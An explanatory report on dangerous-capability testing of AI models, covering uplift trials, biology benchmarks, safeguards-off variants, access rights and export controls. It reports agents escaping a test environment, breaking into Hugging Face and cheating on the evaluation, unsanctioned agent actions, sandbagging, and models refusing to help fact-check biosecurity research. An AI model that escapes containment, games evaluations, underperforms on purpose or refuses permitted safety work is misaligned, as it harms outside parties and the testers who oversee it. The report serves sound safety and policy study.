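# Safety evaluations that require handling the hazards they are meant to prevent

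## Why some safety tests need dangerous material

AI developers and governments test advanced AI models to learn whether they could help people do serious harm, and some of these tests require the tester to handle the hazard itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, routinely runs such tests. It studies models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and other developers, often before release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. A commercial model would refuse to answer many of CAISI's questions. Developers therefore "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST. During these tests, government staff work with a model that would be more useful to a weapon-maker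 or a hacker than anything the developer sells.

This work is usually called dangerous-capability evaluation. It tests whether an AI model can give real help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or the development of weapons, mostly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones. Real help is hard to establish. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model that explains uranium enrichment, for example, does not provide the centrifuges needed to do it. Testers try to capture this difference by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already have. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a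 feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants in a laboratory found that model access had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is not a reliable guide to models of late 2026.

Red-teaming is authorized testing in which people act as attackers to find failures. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, uses it alongside automated question sets. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, red-teamers either take a model through the fixed steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal and see how far the model gets.

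Interpretability research explains a model's behavior from its internal computations. Researchers may want access to the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes an input. They may also want the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Developers guard the weights because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

Much safety testing doesn't require dangerous material. Testers often use a proxy task, a harmless task that calls for similar skills, because directly exploring a capability for mass harm would be dangerous. They then need to show that performance on the proxy predicts performance on the dangerous task. Some questions can't be answered with a proxy. For example, testers can't find out whether an image model will produce illegal images without risking that it does.

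### What a tester may have to handle

The hazards fall into four kinds: information, artifacts, the model itself, and the model's actions during the test. They escape by different routes, so a precaution against one may not protect against another.

The most common dangerous material in these tests is information. To score a model's answers on a dangerous subject, domain experts write a marking scheme describing correct answers, which may be as sensitive as anything the model produces. Transcripts can also be dangerous, because if a red-teamer got past the safeguards, they show how. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators with deep access can learn ways to bypass safeguards and weaknesses in a developer's filters, which would help adversaries if leaked. These are information hazards,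 risks that arise from spreading or using true information. They fall on the public, who had no part in the test. Information can leak through a breached server, a careless appendix, a departing employee or the developer's logs, and once a file has been copied, it can't be recalled. A leak can also spoil the test, since a developer who has the questions can train a model to do well on them.

Artifacts are things that can do damage as they are. A working exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, threatens everyone who runs that software until they install a fix. It can get out if the file leaks or if someone runs it against a live machine by mistake. Biological samples threaten laboratory staff first and then the people around them, through infection, a spill or theft. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) harms the children it depicts each time it circulates, and in Britain and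 the United States possessing it is a crime even if it never gets out. A UK legal defense for testers addresses this difficulty.

The model being tested can also be dangerous. A safeguards-off variant is a version given to testers with some or all refusals and filters removed; developers often call it "helpful-only", and some evaluators call it "railfree". Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. Anyone who stole the evaluator's login could do the same. The developer can cut off access to a variant that runs on its own servers, but not to stolen weights. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, noted that experts at the time thought a determined state could steal frontier weights. The *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), lists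 secure infrastructure for outside audits, including protection against model theft, as something the field still has to build.

The last hazard is the model's own actions. Many tests now involve agents, which are models that plan and carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. An agent being tested for hacking skill may reach a real system and harm someone who never agreed to take part. A network connection or a working credential is enough for this to happen, even if no one leaks or steals anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. That same month, UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

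### Refusal and lack of capability

A public model will normally refuse a request for help with a nerve agent, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model has learned enough to help. Developers train models to refuse, and many add a classifier, a separate program that screens a model's inputs and outputs and blocks some of them. Both measures control what reaches the user, but they don't necessarily remove what the model has learned.

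*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities in language models, separately measures what a model knows, how well its defenses hold over repeated rounds of attack, and how harmful its answers are. A knowledge score alone overstates the risk, because a knowledgeable model may still refuse. A defense score alone understates it. If a model refuses 97 requests in 100 and answers the other three completely, its refusal rate is excellent, but three answers may be all an attacker needs. The harm score covers only the requests a model answers, so a model that refuses everything gets no score, and the tester doesn't learn how harmful its answers would be if its defenses failed.

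Evaluators need to know what a model can do without its safeguards, because safeguards can fail after release. An attacker may find a way round them, a thief may strip them from stolen weights, or the developer may misconfigure them. UK AISI therefore asked developers for a "Helpful Only" version of the model alongside the version meant for the public, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and access to fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. Charnock and colleagues also argue that evaluators need more than public access, because guardrails on a public product can hide how capable a model is and limits on the number of queries may prevent a statistically sound result. They add that seeing the model's written-out reasoning helps an evaluator tell whether the model is refusing a task or cannot do it.

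Customers never use the stripped model, so testing it alone would exaggerate the danger that today's product poses to the public. This is why UK AISI wanted both versions. Tests of the stripped version show how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, while tests of the public version show how hard it is to make them fail. A test meant only to find out whether a filter holds does not need the stripped version and should attack the filter as customers encounter it.

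Removing a model's safeguards still does not reveal everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations establish only a lower bound on capability. In their best example, from cybersecurity, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws on one benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognizes a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Finding nothing in a safeguards-off variant is better evidence than refusals from a public chatbot, but it does not prove that the capability is absent.

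### Who does the testing, and by what right

Developers' own teams have the fullest access and don't need an outsider's permission to use their own models. But they also have a stake in the result, which is the main argument for using outside testers. The position of outside testers varies a great deal.

The European Union has the clearest legal authority to demand access to models for evaluation. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to require this access for general-purpose models and to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it already has is insufficient, or to investigate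 systemic risks at EU level. It must first consult a board of member states. It may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, so some private evaluators could work under its authority. The article provides for access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not explicitly mention weights or versions of a model with safeguards turned off, so a dispute over access to either would depend on how broadly that wording is interpreted.

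UK AISI has no comparable power. It depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). It found that UK AISI lacks a regulator's powers, and that a company cooperating voluntarily can still withhold an unreleased model. The committee listed the lack of statutory access powers second among ten gaps. Ministers have defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation.

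The United States also relies on developers' agreement. CAISI tests under contracts with developers, and Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds a newer voluntary scheme. Developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Section 3(c) rules out reading the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that coverage has gaps if major developers decline to join. It also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government has stronger tools than the order. Outsiders cannot easily judge the voluntary scheme because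 the White House finalized its framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Governments have access to classified information that private testers mostly lack. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of what is now UK AISI, claimed that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The claim holds for tests built on classified information but is too strong for the field as a whole, because private specialists also do security-related work. For example, the biosecurity organization SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

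Contracted and nonprofit evaluators of this sort see what the developer agrees to show them. They include METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, and the defense contractor Booz Allen. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs. Some closeness is hard to avoid because the people best able to test a frontier model have often worked on one.

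Independent academics and security researchers have the weakest position. Most use the public product under its terms of service, or study models whose weights anyone can download. Some get a less restricted model through a trusted access program, which a company offers to users it has vetted. Others look for a safe harbor, a rule or promise that protects people from legal action or account suspension if they meet set conditions.

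A developer's permission does not by itself make it legal to handle the material. The two main sets of US export rules are the EAR, which the Commerce Department runs for dual-use items, and the ITAR, which the State Department runs for military items. Under both, releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to another country, called a "deemed export". In principle, a tester could export a transcript containing such information by showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office.

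### Two ways to fail

Whoever authorizes one of these tests can err in two ways. First, the test may not happen, or may be done so badly that it misses a capability, and the developer then releases the model with a false belief about what it can do. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A poor test can also exaggerate a danger and keep a useful model from people who need it. Second, the test itself may cause harm, through a leaked marking scheme, stolen weights, an agent operating uncontrolled in someone else's network, or a researcher who commits an offense.

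Precautions against harm often make the test worse. Cutting an agent off from the internet protects bystanders but makes the test less realistic. CSIS accepts this, and holds that after recent containment failures safe tests should not perfectly reproduce real settings. Restricting an evaluator to questions and answers makes theft less likely but the result less certain. Charnock and colleagues believe companies can avoid much of this uncertainty with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. They may be right, but they draw heavily on practice in other industries, and giving an auditor a frontier model with its refusals removed is more unusual than sharing financial records.

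The two failures also come to light differently. If a test breaks into someone's servers, the incident has a date and a victim and usually makes the news, but a capability that nobody looked for leaves no record until someone uses it. An authority that counts only incidents may therefore keep tightening its rules without learning which dangerous capabilities they kept testers from finding.

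## Deciding how much hazard a test needs

Most of the published argument about how much hazard a safety test needs concerns biology, where tests range from exam questions on textbook facts to virologists asking a model without safeguards about a real pathogen. A more hazardous test isn't always more informative. A tester who wants to know whether beginners could follow a model's advice in a laboratory learns more by watching beginners work on a harmless virus than by reading a model's answers about a lethal one.

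| Type of test | What it measures | What it cannot show | Hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on public knowledge | Whether the model knows facts close to a dangerous subject | Whether anyone could act on the answers | Little, if experts remove sensitive questions |
| Expert questions kept private | Whether the model can solve practical problems that defeat many specialists | Whether a beginner would ask the right question or could use the answer | A sensitive file of questions and answers |
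| Proxy tasks with harmless organisms or simulated networks | Whether the model can carry out a longer piece of work | Whether the skill carries over to the dangerous version | Laboratory accidents, or an agent that leaves the simulation |
| Randomized uplift trials | How much better people do with the model than without it | What more skilled or more patient people could do | Participants who have learned sensitive skills, and records of the help they got |
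| Expert red-teaming on real threats | Whether the model gives correct help with the dangerous task | How a beginner would fare | Transcripts that an attacker could use |

### Questions anyone may read

In early 2024, developers kept most of their tests of dangerous knowledge private, so outside researchers could not check or use them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published a test that anyone could run, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It cost over $200,000 to develop and, according to the paper, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, with 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The writers avoided the most dangerous knowledge and aimed for facts that lead up to it, are closely related to it or form one part of it. They expected a model that did well on these facts to do well on the dangerous ones too.

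The team dropped every question that subject experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts examined each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export rules. The team also held back some topics altogether, including new material on the release of pandemic pathogens.

Because of this caution, WMDP leaves out the knowledge people worry about most. Li and colleagues tested how much that mattered by turning the 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive into a private exam. Two openly available models scored about the same on the private exam as on the public questions, both before and after the team trained them to forget dangerous biology. Removing the questions therefore seems to have done little harm to WMDP as a measure of biological knowledge. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from two fairly small models and one subject.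 It also compares one multiple-choice exam with another, and scores on both could rise together without any change in a model's ability to help someone build something.

Li and colleagues acknowledged that a model with a high WMDP score may still be unable to put the facts together into a working sequence of steps, though one with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. Leading models soon scored too high for WMDP to provide that reassurance. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that human experts score 60% on WMDP and OpenAI's o1, now an old model, scores about 87%. Researchers can still use WMDP for its other purpose, which is to check whether an attempt to delete dangerous knowledge from a model has worked.

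### Exams that stay private

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a much harder exam. According to the research group Epoch AI, it covers the troubleshooting of complex virology experiments, often with images, and its questions were meant to be impossible to find online. Many draw on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. The format adds to the difficulty, because candidates must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used the VCT among other exams.

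In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on the VCT with its biological classifiers switched off. SecureBio gives the expert baseline as 21.6%. The model did equally well on VCT-v2, a revision that makes shortcuts harder. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge and not its defenses. SecureBio studies refusals separately with a test called BioTIER.

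The model scored nearly three times as high as the experts, but that doesn't make it three times as good as a virologist. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, unlike virologists solving problems in a laboratory. The exam also requires every correct statement, so it gives little credit for partial knowledge. Even so, the gap is too wide to claim that the model lacks expert knowledge of the subject.

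SecureBio describes its question sets as running from general biology to "practical troubleshooting of weaponizable agents", which is the most likely reason for restricting the VCT. A public copy with answers would give someone working on such an agent a collection of solved problems. Publication would also ruin the exam. During their study, Zhang and colleagues learned that a few participants had found questions from two public benchmarks online, and they stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are any good.

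A test that every leading model passes can still help compare them. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a harder set still does. They also found that recent progress has come mostly on difficult tasks that theory links to real risks.

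### What a passing score leaves open

A developer can learn more from a model failing an exam than from it passing. If a model cannot answer questions about virology even when testers get its best work, it is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through it. But a beginner may get little help from a model that answers well, because they still have to think of the right question, notice wrong answers, find materials and equipment, and do the work by hand. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial described below, notes that companies could until recently cite below-expert scores to help rule out danger. That became difficult in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

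Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefense, reviews hundreds of papers on this problem in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). He is mainly concerned with what biosecurity tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for tests with clear controls and realistic conditions, and advised policymakers not to require assessments that lack rigor.

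Turner gave a group of AI agents the review's manuscript and the cited papers to check its facts, but nearly every model eventually refused because of the subject, so Turner checked everything by hand. This is a documented case of a safeguard obstructing safety research. The obstacle came from the developers rather than any law, and it delayed the work without stopping it.

### Trials with beginners

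The direct way to test whether a model helps beginners is to give it to some and not to others. Zhang and colleagues did this with eight sets of biology problems that required a computer but no laboratory. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had expert scores for comparison, and participants with AI models beat the experts on three of them. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting all the help available. The study was small. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice work, and 47 others did the programming tasks, typically one each.

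The 153-person trial that CSIS cites examined the question in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran it in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited people with almost no laboratory experience, gave everyone safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 participants could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers.

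Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a type used in gene therapy, engineered to carry a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

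The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

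That is well below the fourfold gain on screen-based tasks, though the models were of roughly the same generation. The two figures measure different things, so their ratio means little, but both studies suggest that much of the help models give on screen does not carry over to laboratory work.

The trial was too small to answer its question. Its planners had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Active Site acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. Results on single tasks, where about half the participants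 succeed, are statistically clearer but are less direct evidence of whether someone could do the whole job.

Bad advice from the models explains part of the poor result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, used the AI group's transcripts and notebooks to re-examine one step of the DNA task, the choice of starting materials, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 people as choosing correctly because the right materials were somewhere in their order. The notebooks showed that only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. That figure may overstate how well beginners in general would do with the right materials and method, since people who chose well may also have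 been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the earlier models made.

Inexperience may also be a weaker safeguard than people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. The trial partly supports these estimates. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the planners had expected to be difficult, but very few people in either group completed all three core tasks in eight weeks.

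### What a harmless stand-in allows one to infer

Success with a harmless virus is evidence that people could succeed with a dangerous one only to the extent that the two tasks require the same skills. Failure is reassuring if the stand-in task is easier than the real one, and success is alarming if it is harder. Success at an easier task and failure at a harder one are both hard to interpret.

Active Site's trial was easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA work, and broke the job into separate tasks, so no participant had to carry a project through from start to finish. But participants worked only four hours a day for eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help, restrictions that a determined attacker would not face. The trial therefore supports the fairly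 narrow conclusion that mid-2025 models did not enable many beginners to do this kind of work within two months. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

Tests on harmless organisms can sometimes support a stronger claim than an exam can. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This showed that AI can help experts design a working virus. It did not show whether the method would work for viruses that infect people, and it gave no reason to think a beginner could use it, since the researchers were specialists with specially adapted models.

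In cybersecurity the stand-in is usually a simulated network, and the gap is narrower because an attack that works on simulated machines will often work on real ones running the same software. A simulation may still lack defenders who would notice an intruder, and it is harmless only while it stays isolated. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation, so the failed isolation both harmed an outside company and undermined the test result.

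### Experts and real threats

In the most hazardous tests, specialists question a model about the dangerous task itself. SecureBio's virologists did this by hand with pre-release versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio also tested whether the model, acting as an agent, could get past companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. A version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. This test measures, almost directly, a skill that an attacker would want.

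Expert red-teaming is a good way to find out whether a model can produce the right answer, but a poor way to measure uplift for beginners. An expert knows which follow-up question to ask and may correct a mistake without noticing, so a successful session shows what the model and the expert can do together. These sessions also usually lack a comparison group. Trials with experts could fix this, but Righetti expects them to be much harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

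### The case for stopping at proxies

Most developers can't wait for a laboratory trial. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13, and the model went on sale on November 17. Active Site's trial took eight weeks of laboratory work and more than a year of effort by a team of four, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

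In the METR post, Righetti proposes separating the two kinds of test. Developers would run benchmarks on every model, and independent teams would run a trial about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean for real people. If a trial found more danger than expected, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. The cost is manageable, at $1.9 million for the trial compared with an estimated $400,000 for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Righetti says the main shortage is skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation. Preparing the trial included getting ethics approval, but Righetti doesn't name that or any other rule as the main barrier.

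A second argument for proxies is that a more exact measure of a model's abilities won't change the developer's plan if it already intends to release the model with strict safeguards. SecureBio's most important finding about GPT-6.2 Astra concerned refusals rather than biological knowledge. An early version with its classifiers off rarely refused the DNA-screening task, and OpenAI corrected this before launch.

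Both arguments hold for most releases of closed models, whose weights stay on the company's servers. They are weaker if nobody updates the trials. They fail for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it. Righetti makes the same exception, and adds cases where the possible harm between trials would be intolerable or the wait for the next trial would be too long.

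The stakes are high enough to justify some delay. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only a judgment about a hypothetical result, but it gives decision-makers some idea of how much a trial could matter.

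### Working through one decision

Suppose a developer has a new closed model and wants to know whether it would help novices produce a dangerous virus. The developer can release the model with trained refusals alone, or add classifiers and reserve the less restricted version for vetted users. Before testing, it should write down which results would lead to which choice. If every result would lead to the same choice, it doesn't need the test.

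Public questions are not useful here because a frontier model will almost certainly score well on them. The developer should begin with private expert questions. If the model does much worse than the experts, and the testers have made a serious effort to get its best work, the developer can stop there. If it scores 61% and its predecessor scored 58%, the exam no longer helps the developer judge how much the model could help novices. The result still shows that the new model is not a large improvement on its predecessor, but a harder exam would only confirm that it knows a lot of virology.

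The next step, still cheap and harmless, is to test the new model on the parts of the Active Site tasks where the 2025 models gave bad advice. If the new model gets them right, the old trial is no longer reassuring, and the developer should add the stricter safeguards at launch while it waits for a new trial with a harmless virus. If the AI group does much better in that trial, the developer should keep the safeguards. If both groups often succeed, novices can do the work without AI, and restricting the model would not remove most of the danger. If both groups rarely succeed, the developer has some evidence for relaxing the safeguards, though the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the trial.

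A test on the real threat would add information about the steps that the harmless version leaves out, such as those specific to the dangerous virus. Experts could examine these steps on paper using a version of the model without safeguards, so no novice would need to handle a pathogen. If the model did well, the developer would keep its existing safeguards, but if it proved unreliable at an essential step, the developer would have a reason to loosen them. So for a closed model with strict safeguards, the hazardous test is worth its risks mainly when someone proposes to relax them. A developer that intends to publish the weights can't rely on safeguards afterward, so it needs the results before release.

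## Export controls on weapons-related test results

When specialists question a model about a real pathogen, US export law may cover the transcript, and the team may need a government license to share it with foreign colleagues. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, so this affects the people best able to run the tests. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), all lawyers and two of them formerly at the State Department, describe the problem in detail in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*. They argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may make it harder to find out whether AI models could help someone build one.

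### What the EAR and the ITAR cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the EAR, which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). These include listed pathogens and toxins, as well as "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of proprietary information about how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 pandemic flu strain or ricin. A test can come under the EAR if the model's answers contain such information, or if the evaluators include it in their prompts, marking schemes or reports.

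The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers through its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, cover biological agents designed or modified for military purposes and "technical data" about them. Even an informal conversation about how a model could help weaponize anthrax might count as technical data. A single transcript can fall under both the ITAR and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, for example if it covers producing an organism and then turning it into a weapon.

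Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that both definitions apply equally to AI-generated text, because they depend on what the information is for, regardless of who or what produced it. The article also reports a small test by the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work. With help from an expert who used to classify items for DDTC, the institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category of military item. The institute didn't build anything to check the answers, and it has not named the categories, so outsiders can't tell whether they included biology. Still, the result suggests that testers can obtain controlled material unintentionally.

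### Why confidential results usually need a license

The EAR exclude "published" information and fundamental research, and the ITAR exclude information in the "public domain" and general scientific principles. If a model repeats a textbook passage, the tester can therefore generally show the answer to anyone. The exclusions differ, however, so the same fact may be controlled under one set of rules but not the other. Information on a website open to everyone counts as published under the EAR, while the ITAR list particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published.

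Test results often qualify for neither exclusion, because both require that the public can get the information, and developers keep the results confidential. A model may also combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published. An answer to one user's question is not a publication, even if the model is open to everyone, because only that user receives it.

Boston University tells its researchers that work on the anthrax bacterium is not fundamental research if there are restrictions on publishing the results. An academic who tests a model under a confidentiality agreement with the developer could lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls for the same reason.

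Evaluators have good reasons to keep dangerous answers secret, as the earlier discussion of private exams showed. But keeping an answer from the public also brings it under export control. Publishing it to avoid that control would be a mistake, since doing so would give everyone the information that the license was meant to protect.

Someone must therefore sort the material before the team shares it. According to Just Security, an expert typically needs hours to compare technical details with the regulations and decide whether a piece of information is controlled. A red-teaming project may produce hundreds of transcripts, so it is usually easier to treat everything as controlled until an expert clears it. It is also usually easier to keep ordinary biology questions in a separate file that the whole team can read.

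### One transcript and three readers

Under the deemed-export rule, a colleague's nationality matters even inside the United States. Suppose the biology team at a San Francisco developer consists of a US citizen, a Canadian and a South African. The last two are on temporary work visas. If they were permanent residents, the rule would treat them like the citizen. The team has a transcript in which a safeguards-off variant describes, in unpublished detail, how to produce a controlled toxin.

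| Reader | If the EAR control the transcript | If the ITAR control the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No export, so no license | No export, so no authorization |
| Canadian | Usually no license required | State Department authorization |
| South African | Commerce Department license, unless an exception applies | State Department authorization |

A US citizen can read the whole file, but only inside the United States, because emailing it to a colleague abroad is an ordinary export.

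The Canadian can probably read the EAR material at once. Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to keep chemical and biological weapons from spreading, and BIS requires no license to share many kinds of biological technology with those members. The ITAR is much stricter. Its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia cover some military items but not controlled information about biological agents. If the transcript also explains how to weaponize the toxin, the Canadian must wait for DDTC's approval, as the South African must.

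South Africa is outside the Australia Group, so sharing even the EAR material with the South African requires a license or an exception. The GOV exception covers foreign government agencies and international organizations that work with the United States or its allies on biodefense or counterproliferation. It applies only to official use, so it could cover a tester from a foreign health ministry but not one employed by a private company. Without an exception, the developer must apply to BIS for a license. According to BIS, officials consider the nature of the end use and how much the export could contribute to a weapons program, and they refuse a license if the contribution would be material. An application for a real safety test should be approved, but the developer has to explain the test to officials who may never have seen one.

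Civil liability for unauthorized exports does not depend on intent, so an honest mistake about a colleague's nationality may still result in a violation. An export can also occur without a tester sharing anything. If a foreign employee obtains controlled information directly from an unrestricted internal model, the company is probably the exporter. Just Security recommends a technology control plan, which universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already use. At an AI company, such a plan would include logs of internal model use, staff screening, limits on file access, training and regular audits.

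### A month for a license, weeks for a test

Bloomfield and colleagues say that either agency can take a month or more to grant a first authorization, while competition pushes developers to finish their tests in weeks. SecureBio, for example, had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that applied for a license on the first day of such a test would probably receive it after the final report.

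The mismatch is less serious for a team that plans ahead. Both agencies can issue authorizations that last several years and allow repeated transfers to named foreign recipients. A developer that works with the same evaluators on every model can apply once, between releases, and have the authorization ready for the next one. This doesn't help if a test turns up something unexpected and the developer needs a specialist the authorization doesn't name. It may not help with repairs either, because engineers who fix a weak safeguard often have to see the answers that got past it, and some of those engineers will be foreign nationals.

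A company in that position can delay its release, restrict the test to US citizens or take the legal risk. Bloomfield and colleagues also worry that companies will cut back their biological testing. This prediction is plausible, but their article gives no example of a test delayed by licensing or an expert excluded because of nationality.

### The ban on assisting weapons programs

The EAR also limit what Americans may do, even if they share nothing with a foreigner. Under *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), no US person may "support" the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a license. Support includes performing any contract, service or employment "you know may assist or benefit" such work. *Biological Agents and Associated Equipment and Technology*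 (2007), a chapter of a government report on export controls, describes how Commerce extended the ban to Australia Group members, so that it applies even in friendly countries. No license exceptions are available, and BIS must refuse a license for support that would make a material contribution to a weapon.

An American tester might persuade a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues say this should not count as support, because testing an AI system is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, and the tester is trying to prevent misuse. The rule's wording partly backs their view, because it refers to services that the person knows may help a weapons activity, and nobody in a properly contained test is making a weapon.

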